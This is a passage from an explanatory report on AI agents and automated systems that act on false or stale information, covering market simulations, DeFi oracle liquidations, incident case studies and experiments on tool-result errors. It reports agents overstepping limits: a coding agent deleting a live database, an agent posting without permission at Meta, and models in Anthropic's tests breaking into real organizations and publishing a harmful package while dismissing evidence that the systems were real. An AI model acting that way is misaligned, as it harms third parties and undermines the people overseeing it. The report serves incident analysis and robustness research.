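This was a severe test. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test measured the models' obedience as well as their belief in false information. With no other traders in the market, nobody had a reason to correct the price.

### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can show that a chain of events follows from stated assumptions, and which assumptions it depends on. These results depend especially on who else is assumed to be trading. In Wang and Saxena's market the price recovers within minutes because the value traders always know the right price, whereas in the market of Ross and colleagues the error lasts because the false comments never stop and no informed trader opposes them. Real markets fall somewhere between these two cases and can move closer to either one during a crash.

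Timing matters almost as much. Wang and Saxena first gave all agents the same four-minute cycle, though real agents don't share one, and 400 agents crashed the market in every run. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed it in 13 per cent of runs and 600 in 97 per cent. Mixed timing therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash without removing the danger.

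The number of agents needed also grows with the size of the market. The basic simulation resembles a thinly traded share. With five times as much trading, a crash takes about 1,500 agents. That is only 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and react the same way to the same headline. None of the three studies measured how often that happens, so they don't show how likely such a crash is. Brokers' records of what agents hold and when they trade would be better evidence. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena.

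## Price oracles and automatic liquidation

After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices. Programs that lend money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, normally have no way to cancel trades. They hold the borrower's collateral, follow fixed rules and complete each sale irreversibly within seconds. They get market prices from a price oracle, a service that supplies data from outside the blockchain. If the oracle supplies a false price, a lending program can sell a sound borrower's collateral while following its rules exactly.

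### How a loan is liquidated

Lenders put tokens into a common pool. A borrower deposits one kind of token as collateral and borrows another kind from the pool. Nobody checks who the borrower is, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan. In *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets*, Lehar and Parlour (2022) studied Aave and Compound, two of the largest lending platforms. They report that most platforms require collateral worth 1.2 to 1.5 times the loan.

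Aave calculates a health factor for each borrower:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

When this falls below 1, anyone may repay some or all of the debt and take collateral at a discount in return. This is called liquidation, and trading bots compete to do it. In one case that Lehar and Parlour traced, a bot repaid $39,330 of debt and received 22.80 ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It sold 21.50 ETH to recover its money and paid 0.85 ETH in transaction fees, leaving a profit of 0.45 ETH, or about $880. The same bot liquidated 42 other loans that day.

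A liquidation bot doesn't need its own money, because it can take out a "flash loan" and repay it within the same transaction. Fast liquidation benefits lenders when a price really falls, but it leaves almost no time to correct a false price.

Liquidation code acts on whatever price it receives, even one that people have openly falsified. Santiment, a data company, describes how Compound's voters temporarily changed a token's price so that a hacker's loan could be liquidated. A recovery team then repaid the loan and seized the collateral, and the price went back to normal.

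### Aave, 10 March 2026

One of the tokens that Aave accepts as collateral is wstETH. It represents ether that its owner has locked up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. As the rewards build up, holders can exchange one wstETH for a slowly growing amount of stETH, a related token worth about one ether. An attacker who made this exchange rate jump could borrow far more than the collateral was worth, so Aave limits the rate with a cap:

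cap = stored rate + allowed growth per second × seconds since the stored time

Aave uses the actual rate or the cap, whichever is lower. The formula works only if the stored rate is the rate from the stored time.

Voters used to change these settings by hand, and only rarely. XG177, in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, proposed having software update them instead. The company Chaos Labs ran the resulting agent, which made its first update on 10 March 2026, about two hours after being authorized to do so. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* gives most of the numbers.

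| | stETH per wstETH |
|---|---|
| Stored rate before the update | 1.1572 |
| Rate seven days earlier, which the agent meant to store | 1.2282 |
| Highest rate it was able to store | 1.1919 |
| Resulting cap | 1.1939 |
| Actual rate at the time | About 1.229 |

Another safeguard lets the stored rate rise by at most 3 per cent every three days, so the agent could store only 1.1919 instead of 1.2282. The stored time had no such limit, and the agent set it to seven days earlier, as planned. The actual rate grows by only about 0.07 per cent a week, so 1.1919 had been correct roughly ten months before. The formula added only one week's growth to it, which put the cap about 2.85 per cent below the actual rate.

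An error of this size matters to people who borrow nearly as much as Aave allows. The affected borrowers owed ether and had wstETH as collateral. The two normally move together, so Aave lets such borrowers keep a very thin margin. Suppose the collateral is worth 100, the threshold is 95 per cent and the debt is 93.1:

before the update: 100 × 0.95 / 93.1 = 1.02

after the update: 97.15 × 0.95 / 93.1 = 0.991

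The loan was safe and is now open to liquidation, although the market price has not changed and the borrower has done nothing. The false price also makes the liquidation more expensive for the borrower. A bot that repays the whole debt can take collateral worth 94.0 at Aave's price, including a 1 per cent bonus, and 96.8 at its true price. The borrower had 6.9 of their own money in the position and is left with 3.2.

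LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reconstructs the timing from the public ledger. The update took effect at about 11:46 UTC, and the first liquidations came in the same block, the batch of transactions added to the blockchain at one time. Within two minutes, bots had carried out 47 liquidations, repaying $26.6 million of debt. They took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk, a group that monitors risk for Aave, noticed within minutes, but by then most of the harm was done. Chaos Labs paused its updates at 13:13, and the correct price returned at 15:54.

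LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million, about three-quarters of it from the false price and the rest from bonuses. The lenders lost nothing. The day after the incident, TokenLogic (2026) proposed in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* that Aave's treasury refund the borrowers in full, which would cost about 513 ETH. Aave had already recovered about 155 ETH, mostly from a firm that assembles transactions into blocks and had passed back part of the profit. Recovering another 42 ETH from one of the traders reduced the net cost to about 317 ETH, or roughly $650,000. One forum member supported the refund but wanted the supplier responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that suppliers would otherwise have no financial reason to test more carefully.

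### The dispute over the cause

Chaos Labs wrote that the incident did not reflect a flaw in the design of the cap or of its own software. In a follow-up to the *Post-Mortem*, it accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but called the problem a "narrow edge case". The problem arose only because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, which left a 6.1 per cent gap to close.

LlamaRisk's reply to the *Post-Mortem* attributes the cause to the Chaos Labs software. The program that the agent was updating had a fixed, public limit of 3 per cent, and a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the mistake. LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome, since it was asking for the right to co-sign such updates, but its technical argument is convincing. The agent was there to fix old stored rates, so its first update was likely to encounter one.

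The test for input failure gives different results for different programs. Aave's lending program and the liquidation bots would have left these loans alone if the price had been right, so for them the cause was bad input. The Chaos Labs agent had the right exchange rate but produced a bad update because its rule ignored the limit, and that update became corrupted input for the next program.

### A false price from the feed itself

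On 4 November 2025 an oracle used by the lender Moonwell priced the token wrsETH at around 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion, when it should be worth about one ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds and made about $1 million.

Aave's price was too low, which hurt borrowers, while Moonwell's was too high, which hurt lenders. The attacker had no reason to repay because the collateral was worth almost nothing compared with the loans. *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, Fechuky's proposal to Moonwell's voters, puts the shortfall at about $3.7 million, more than twice the reserves available to cover it.

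A cap like Aave's would have stopped this by holding the price close to one ether. That is a good reason to keep such caps despite the incident in March. According to Chaos Labs, the cap had run for about two years across many tokens without wrongly lowering a price.

### What protection costs when the fall is real

Lenders can make false prices less dangerous by combining feeds, averaging prices over time, delaying them, limiting each change or asking a person to check them. Most of these measures also slow the response to a true price. In a hypothetical loan, a borrower owes $75 against one coin worth $100, and the lender can liquidate once the debt exceeds 80 per cent of the coin's value, which happens when the price falls below $93.75. The reported price could cross that threshold because a single feed wrongly shows $90 for a minute, or because the coin really falls by $1 a minute until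 it reaches $60.

| Protection | False price of $90 for one minute | Real fall: loan opens after | True price by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrongful liquidation | 6 minutes | $94 |
| Median of three feeds | No effect | 6 minutes | $94 |
| Average over 30 minutes | Price used falls to $99.67 | 19 minutes | $81 |
| Change of at most 3% every 10 minutes | Price used falls to $97 | 30 minutes | $70 |
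| A person approves each price, taking 20 minutes | No effect if the person spots it | 26 minutes | $74 |
| Delay of 30 minutes | No effect if someone cancels it in time | 36 minutes | $64 |

Once the coin is worth less than $75, it no longer covers the debt and the lenders lose money.

Averaging can leave lenders with a loss because the program also uses the average price to decide how much collateral a bot receives. When the loan opens to liquidation, the coin is still worth $81, which is enough to cover the $75 debt. But if the bonus is 5 per cent, a bot that repays $75 gets 0.84 of a coin, which the program values at $78.75 but which would sell for only about $68. No bot would accept that, so the loan stays in place while the coin keeps falling. By the time the average catches up, the coin is worth $60 and the lenders are about $15 short. The delay and the limit on changes cause the same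 problem.

Moonwell had already lost money during a real crash, on 10 October 2025, because oracle prices differed from market prices. According to Fechuky's proposal, the gap was so large that liquidators couldn't close the loans at a profit. Traders also borrowed tokens that the oracle priced too low and sold them for more elsewhere. The bad debt came to about $1.7 million.

Averaging is most useful against brief manipulation. An attacker using a flash loan has to repay it in the same transaction and can't hold a price up for long. If the coin's price jumps from $100 to $1,000 for 12 seconds, the 30-minute average rises by only $6. Averaging may also slow a spiral that Lehar and Parlour found in their data, in which bots sell the collateral they seize, the sales lower its price, and more loans become open to liquidation. But averaging is useless against an error as large as Moonwell's.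 Thirty seconds at the erroneous price of 1.65 million ether would have raised the 30-minute average to about 27,500 ether for a token worth about one. The median over the same half hour would have stayed near one, but would have responded slightly later than the average to a steady real fall.

### Several feeds

Combining feeds is the only protection in the table that adds no delay, but the feeds have to be independent. Compound's software took reported prices from the exchange Coinbase and compared them with an "anchor" price from another exchange, Uniswap, a design that OpenZeppelin (2020) audited in the summer of 2020. On 26 November 2020, DAI, a token meant to be worth $1, rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, so people who had borrowed 100 DAI owed $130 against the same collateral. According to slides by the economist Zhiguo He for the Bank for International Settlements, DAI rose only on Coinbase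 and Uniswap.

Liquidators repaid about 85 million DAI of debt that day. The trades on Coinbase were real, and CryptoGlobe's *103 million liquidated on defi protocol compound after dai price rise* (2020) quoted Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as writing that the "protocol and price feed performed as designed". The code did work as designed, but a brief price on one exchange is a poor measure of what a debt is worth. A median across more exchanges would probably have ignored the spike. Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), a proposal executed the following September after a vote, set aside 6.8 million DAI to compensate borrowers for the 8 per cent liquidation penalty.

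A lender can go further and ignore a token's market price. Aave did this with USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, by pricing it the same as USDT, another dollar token. This spares borrowers from liquidation during a brief panic. The proposal *Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* points out that it also moves the risk to Aave, because if USDe really lost its backing, nobody could liquidate the loans until someone changed the price by hand.

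### Prices and settings

A 20-minute delay is dangerous when the price of a coin is falling, but it would have added almost no risk in Aave's case, because the March update changed a setting for a rate that grows by 0.07 per cent a week. If waiting a day for a person to check the update had added $1,000 of risk, compared with the $1.03 million that the error cost borrowers, the rejection threshold would have favoured waiting whenever the chance of a mistake was above 0.1 per cent. The chance was surely higher than that for a new agent's first update. Rekt's *Aave* notes that no person reviewed the update, which took effect within one block.

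Caps can become too loose if the stored rates go a year without an update. In a later proposal, LlamaRisk warned that old stored rates had let the caps on several tokens drift well above the actual rates, so an attacker could inflate a price before the cap applied.

A person might also have missed the mistake, since 1.1919 and a date seven days earlier both look reasonable. A calculation is more reliable, and Chaos Labs plans to have its software reject any update that would put the cap below the current rate plus some room for growth. This would have blocked a cap of 1.1939 when the rate was 1.229. It wouldn't delay Aave's response to a real fall in the rate, because Aave uses the actual rate whenever that is below the cap.

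Chaos Labs was more wary of a suggestion to pause liquidations automatically whenever a price drops abnormally. It argued that the cap must be able to fall below the reported rate, because that is how the cap rejects a rate an attacker has inflated. A pause would also stop the liquidations that protect lenders in a real crash, much as the trading firms' pauses in 2010 removed buyers.

Delays on changing settings can do harm if they also apply to repairs. When Moonwell had another pricing error in February 2026, a monitoring firm detected it within four minutes and cut the amount that people could borrow to almost nothing. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period totaling five days, and according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, nobody could bypass them while the liquidations continued. A lender can avoid this by delaying new settings but allowing an immediate return to the last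 setting that worked.

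## Incidents in which deployed AI agents relied on stale or false information

Anyone can reconstruct Aave's liquidations to the second because they are recorded on a public ledger. But when an agent built on a language model acts on bad information, outsiders usually depend on what its owner, its maker or a journalist publishes afterwards. These accounts often leave it unclear whether the damage was done by the agent itself or by a person who followed its advice.

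### One assistant, 22 silent failures

The most detailed record, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), describes 22 failures in a single personal assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The assistant runs on one Mac and sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs gather notes, papers and other material, pass them to language models and send the results to the owner.

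Wu included a failure only if it reached the live system, continued for a time while every automatic indicator looked normal, and was followed by a full written analysis. Wu sorts the failures by how each error went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | The code is right, but the live computer behaves differently from the one the developers used | An invalid character stopped a text-processing tool, which kept the monitoring script down for seven days |
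| Wrong assumption | 4 | Files or input don't have the form the code expects | A model left out one line of its answer, and every later field shifted by one place |
| Swallowed error | 5 | A program detects the error but drops it, or strips out its cause | A used-up quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Invented content | 4 | The system turns an error or stray text into a believable false statement | An error page became a report of a crisis |
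| Omission | 8 | Someone skips a setup step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

Many of these incidents are not input failures. For example, a job that nobody scheduled received no false data. The four cases of invented content come closest, because in three of them a language model normally processed text that should not have been in its input. In the fourth, a call to the model failed, a simple filter sent out leftover headings as a weekly review, and the program recorded a success.

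### From an error page to a platform crisis

One of the invented stories began with a single malformed character:

1. A nightly job was looking for common themes in about 290 notes. The bad character cut off one of its requests to a language model halfway through.
2. The program that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job wrote its error messages to the same output as its results, so the next program saved the message as a result.
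4. The store of saved results, or cache, filled with these messages. The job then asked a language model to find connections among them.
5. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the owner as a routine digest. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.

In the greenhouse, the format check rejects the text "ERR" in place of a number. A language model accepts any text, so in this incident malformed input became a plausible wrong statement. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The most important repair changed a few characters so that error messages went to a separate output. Rejecting any saved result that started with "HTTP Error" would probably have worked too, but such a check catches only errors that someone has thought of.

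True information also caused errors when it arrived without a label. The assistant once stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the Mac. Another time, a model received a list of the day's relevant research papers and falsely announced that the owner's software had been publicly released. The alert and the papers were both genuine, so checking their authenticity would not have prevented these errors.

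### Who noticed, and how late

A person reading the output caught about 70 per cent of the failures, with complaints such as "this digest looks shallow". The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks on its setup kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read what the assistant sends.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the setup checks would have prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. The guards added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

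The study included a failure only if the automatic indicators stayed normal, so it would leave out anything the checks had caught in advance. This makes the zero less striking, and it also raises the share of failures that people caught. The 87 per cent is mostly a judgment about the new guards, though there is some direct evidence for it. Wu deliberately introduced 16 faults, ten of them copies of past incidents, and after some additions the guards caught all 16. Fixing a fault only where it appeared worked badly. Two days after Wu fixed one script that lacked a necessary line, an automatic editing tool made the same mistake in eight others.

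Sixty-seven of the checks also failed silently for months, running no code but reporting a pass each time. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check didn't report a failure.

Wu puts the silent periods at 13 hours to 60 days, but the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed, so the lower figure may not cover every incident. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a filename that the system reserved for control instructions. This made the model answer every message with a short code, which another program removed, so the owner received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup failed because the Mac's security settings blocked access to the external disk. The settings also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal.

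These findings all come from one system with one owner, and Wu doesn't expect the frequencies to hold elsewhere. The owner may also be unusually attentive, which would raise the 70 per cent figure. Wu classified the failures with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had also helped to build the assistant, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reviewer repeated the classification, although the 22 reports are public. The data exclude failures that were still silent in June, so the longest may well have stayed silent for more than 60 days.

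### Agents that acted on a wrong picture of the world

In two other incidents of early 2026, an agent did serious damage itself and its owner published a detailed account.

On 26 February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live website and database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explained how in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer when he changed to a new one.

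Terraform's state file, which lists the infrastructure it manages, was missing, so Terraform treated the list as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old computer's files for comparison. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev let it run, and Terraform deleted the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

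This incident involved two kinds of corrupted data. One was a missing value read as zero. The other was a mislabelled file, because the agent used the old list, a genuine record of the platform, as a list of duplicates. The duplicates were about an hour old, so a rule against deleting anything created before that evening would have saved the database.

AWS, which hosted the platform, found a hidden copy and restored it about 24 hours later. Grigorev blames himself more than the agent, which had advised keeping the two projects separate. He had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests.

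The other agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away about $450,000 in cryptocurrency while trying to send a stranger about $300. Its owner, Nik Pash, had given it a Twitter account and a wallet, and strangers had created a token in its name and given it 5 per cent of the supply. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash traces the mistake to a crash. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the agent's conversation unusable, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading the old messages.

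After a crash, the agent recovered its personality and its habit of sending tokens to people who begged for money, but not the fact that it already owned a large number of tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from that purchase. The balance was correct, so the error came from the missing memory. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have given the right number. The software normally saves important facts to a file before it shortens a long conversation, but it had no similar step for crashes.

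Pash's account seems more likely than the suggestion, reported by ChainCatcher, that the agent misplaced a decimal point when it sent 52,439,283 tokens instead of about 52,439. Pash says the agent sent every token in the wallet, and a decimal error would match the full balance only by coincidence. A limit on the value of a single gift would have stopped either mistake.

### A false premise in security tests

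Anthropic's models attacked real organizations during tests whose instructions falsely described a simulation with no internet access. The tests measured hacking skill by asking a model to find hidden text in an invented company's network. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and models broke into outside systems in four incidents. One model, Claude Mythos 5, also published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

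At first Anthropic treated the incidents largely as a problem of bad input. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned, even though the attacks had started because of false instructions. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly.

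Its best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79 per cent of the results, whereas during the incident the model clearly read the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original model often didn't raise the subject. But the original model described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of its actions, so the direct question probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

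Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point, the model said the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, and in about 88 per cent when the signs of a real system were stronger. It kept acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

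So bad input was a cause, since the model mostly stopped when it was told the truth plainly. But it also had ample reason to doubt the input. Suppose a model starts with a 99 per cent probability that it is in a simulation, and each sign it meets is only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet as in a good imitation. After 26 independent signs, it should consider the real internet more likely. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The signs were not fully independent, since one very good imitation could have produced them all, and the July report rightly noted that such tests often include realistic details. Even so, the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

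The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Correcting the statement about internet access might not have helped in that case, but hints that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An internal research model did test its surroundings but wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped, although it continued in most replays.

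Anthropic assessed its own products and relied heavily on language models to grade the replays. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the rest for its own investigation. The tests ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### People who acted on an agent's advice

Stale information can do the same damage when a person carries out the last step, but that person has a chance to question it. In March 2026, an Amazon engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon disclosed this while disputing press reports about a series of failures on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the real fault lay in systems that let one team's error spread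 too far.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, gives AI a larger role, summarizing reports by the Financial Times and CNBC, which had seen internal documents. Amazon had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. A document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, but someone deleted the line before the meeting. A senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

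The two accounts agree about the wiki page, but neither identifies which incident it contributed to, so the six-hour failure can't be attributed to it. Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" also oversimplifies, because the tool's advice was one of the causes even if better systems would have contained the error. The tool could have shown the engineer when someone last edited the page, though an old page may still be accurate.

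A similar case at Meta the same month is less useful because nobody has published why the agent's advice was wrong. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer without permission, and when an employee followed it, sensitive data became visible to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours and quotes Meta as saying that "no user data was mishandled". The agent may have relied on a stale document, as at Amazon, or made a mistake.

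The worst harm from stale data in 2026 came from a decision that people approved, a US airstrike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) puts the deaths at more than 150 civilians, most of them children, and cites reports that the target list relied on outdated intelligence describing the building as part of a military base. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, says that an analyst had noticed by 2019 that the building's use had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not linked to the main database. Some military staff expected Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

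According to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, the databases did contain other warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them because they were in a hurry to supply targets. An age check does not help if people can dismiss it without rechecking the data. It is still unclear how much Maven contributed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

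### Gaps in the records

Public incident databases can't replace first-hand accounts. The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says Lobstar Wilde misread a request for a small donation. A developer who believed this would try to fix how the agent reads messages, but Pash's account suggests the fault was in how it remembers balances. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) says the agent "acted without approval", which is true of the forum post but obscures the role of the employee who acted on it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gets the order of events at Meta right, but hedges nearly every statement with "reportedly" or "allegedly" because it depends on press reports.

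Press summaries can also leave out a cause of an incident. Fortune (2026) attributed the database deletion at DataTalks.Club to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake produced only the duplicates. The database would have survived if the old state file had not replaced the new one.

None of these sources records how often an agent received bad information and noticed that it was bad, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. That requires controlled experiments. The sources also overrepresent dramatic losses and owners who are willing to admit their losses.

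In 2025 Ezell and colleagues proposed standard contents for agent incident reports. Wu would add how long the failure stayed silent and who finally noticed it. By that measure, Anthropic's test incidents were worse than anything in Wu's study. The earliest was in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. By the time Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the three organizations affected in the other incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

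## Experiments on whether language-model agents notice wrong tool results

To measure how often agents notice bad information, researchers give an agent a task and secretly alter one or more tool results (what a program, search engine or database returns when the agent calls it). They then compare the run with one in which the tools worked.

### What the experiments measure

Suppose a user asks an agent what two nights in a hotel will cost. The room costs $150 a night, but the researchers change the booking tool's result to $90. The run can end in at least four ways:

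| What the agent does | Notices the error? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that $90 looks too low, checks another site and answers $300 | Yes | Yes |
| Happens to check another site and answers $300 without comment | Not visibly | Yes |
| Writes in its private reasoning that $90 looks too low, but answers $180 | Yes | No |
| Answers $180 | No | No |

Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish an agent that noticed the error from one that got the answer right by luck. The better experiments therefore measure noticing, recovery (getting back on course after the error) and the final answer separately.

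Checking only whether an agent completed its task can miss mistakes. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* (2026) describes airline customer-service agents whose lookups failed. Some still completed the task, but changed the airline's records without having seen the information that would have justified the change.

In an early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave language models a broken calculator and also tested an agent that follows instructions in a simulated physical setting. They pointed out that a bad request to a tool often produces an error message, whereas most failures of the tool itself are silent. The models often accepted wrong results that came without an error message. Sun and colleagues asked the models to accept or reject a result. Later experiments test the harder task of noticing an error while working on something else.

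### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test software introduced one fault and then let the tools work normally. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind was silent. The call succeeded and the result had the right format, but a number was off by 20 to 60 per cent, a list was missing an item or a field had the wrong content.

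Another language model then read the tool result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials contained a fault. Its judgments matched a person's in 86 per cent of the 92 trials that both assessed.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
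| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row is essential for interpreting the other two. Agents reported a problem in more than a quarter of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8 per cent would have reported one whatever the tool returned. As a rough correction, suppose that agents that miss a fault still report some problem 26.8 per cent of the time. The share that really detected the wrong value is then

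(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44 per cent

The same correction gives 88 per cent for explicit errors. So agents probably detected fewer than half of the wrong values, and the gap between the two kinds of fault is wider than in the raw figures. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 24 tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for wrong values before correction is 46 to 71 per cent.

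Agents noticed each of the three explicit faults about 91 per cent of the time, even though the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result. Some of the wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, would have failed a simple plausibility check.

Recovery appears much better. Kraishan compared the final state of the files, bookings and orders with the state that the same model reached without a fault. The two states matched in 60.4 per cent of trials with a wrong value. Models don't act identically each time, so even two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 per cent.

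This measure misses an important kind of harm, though, because the silent fault changed what the agent read and left the underlying records correct. If an agent tells a driver that the tank holds 45 liters when it holds 30, the driver runs out of fuel even though every record still matches.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases with confusing tool descriptions, unclear requests, altered results or faults while a tool was running. Altered results caused the most trouble. Fixed rules scored the answers, so this finding doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. But the altered results also included missing and conflicting evidence, so the finding isn't only about plausible wrong values.

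### When search results replace a correct answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often a false tool result ends up in the final answer. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarizes documents, and a program that runs code. They used two measures:

- The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the false content, out of those in which a tool returned it.
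- The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

The override rate is the more informative of the two. An agent searches because it may not know the answer, so believing a false result on an unfamiliar subject is unsurprising.

| Tool | Plausible false content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
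| Web search | A wrong but believable answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summary | One main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | Numbers up to twice or down to half the true size, half of them with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

One question was which animal first orbited the Earth. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered "Laika". In the search test, the agent chose its own search terms and received up to five results. A language model had already rewritten the relevant passages to name Albert II instead, a monkey that the United States launched in 1949, eight years before Laika's flight, on a rocket that did not reach orbit. Several models then gave Albert II as their final answer.

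Searching again would not have helped, because the test also altered the results of every later search, removing the correct answer wherever it appeared. The agent saw several web pages that agreed with one another, but the same alteration had made them all wrong. A careful reader might still have wondered why none of them mentioned Laika.

Agents rejected many absurd answers. For a question about the German chancellor, different versions of the results gave a plausible false answer (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), an invented one (a fictional person, Teslan Fengrave) and an unrelated one ("11"). Across all the questions, agents adopted 68.0 per cent of the plausible answers, 36.9 per cent of the invented ones and 12.6 per cent of the unrelated ones. Agents therefore seem to check plausibility in some way, but an out-of-date answer is likely to pass.

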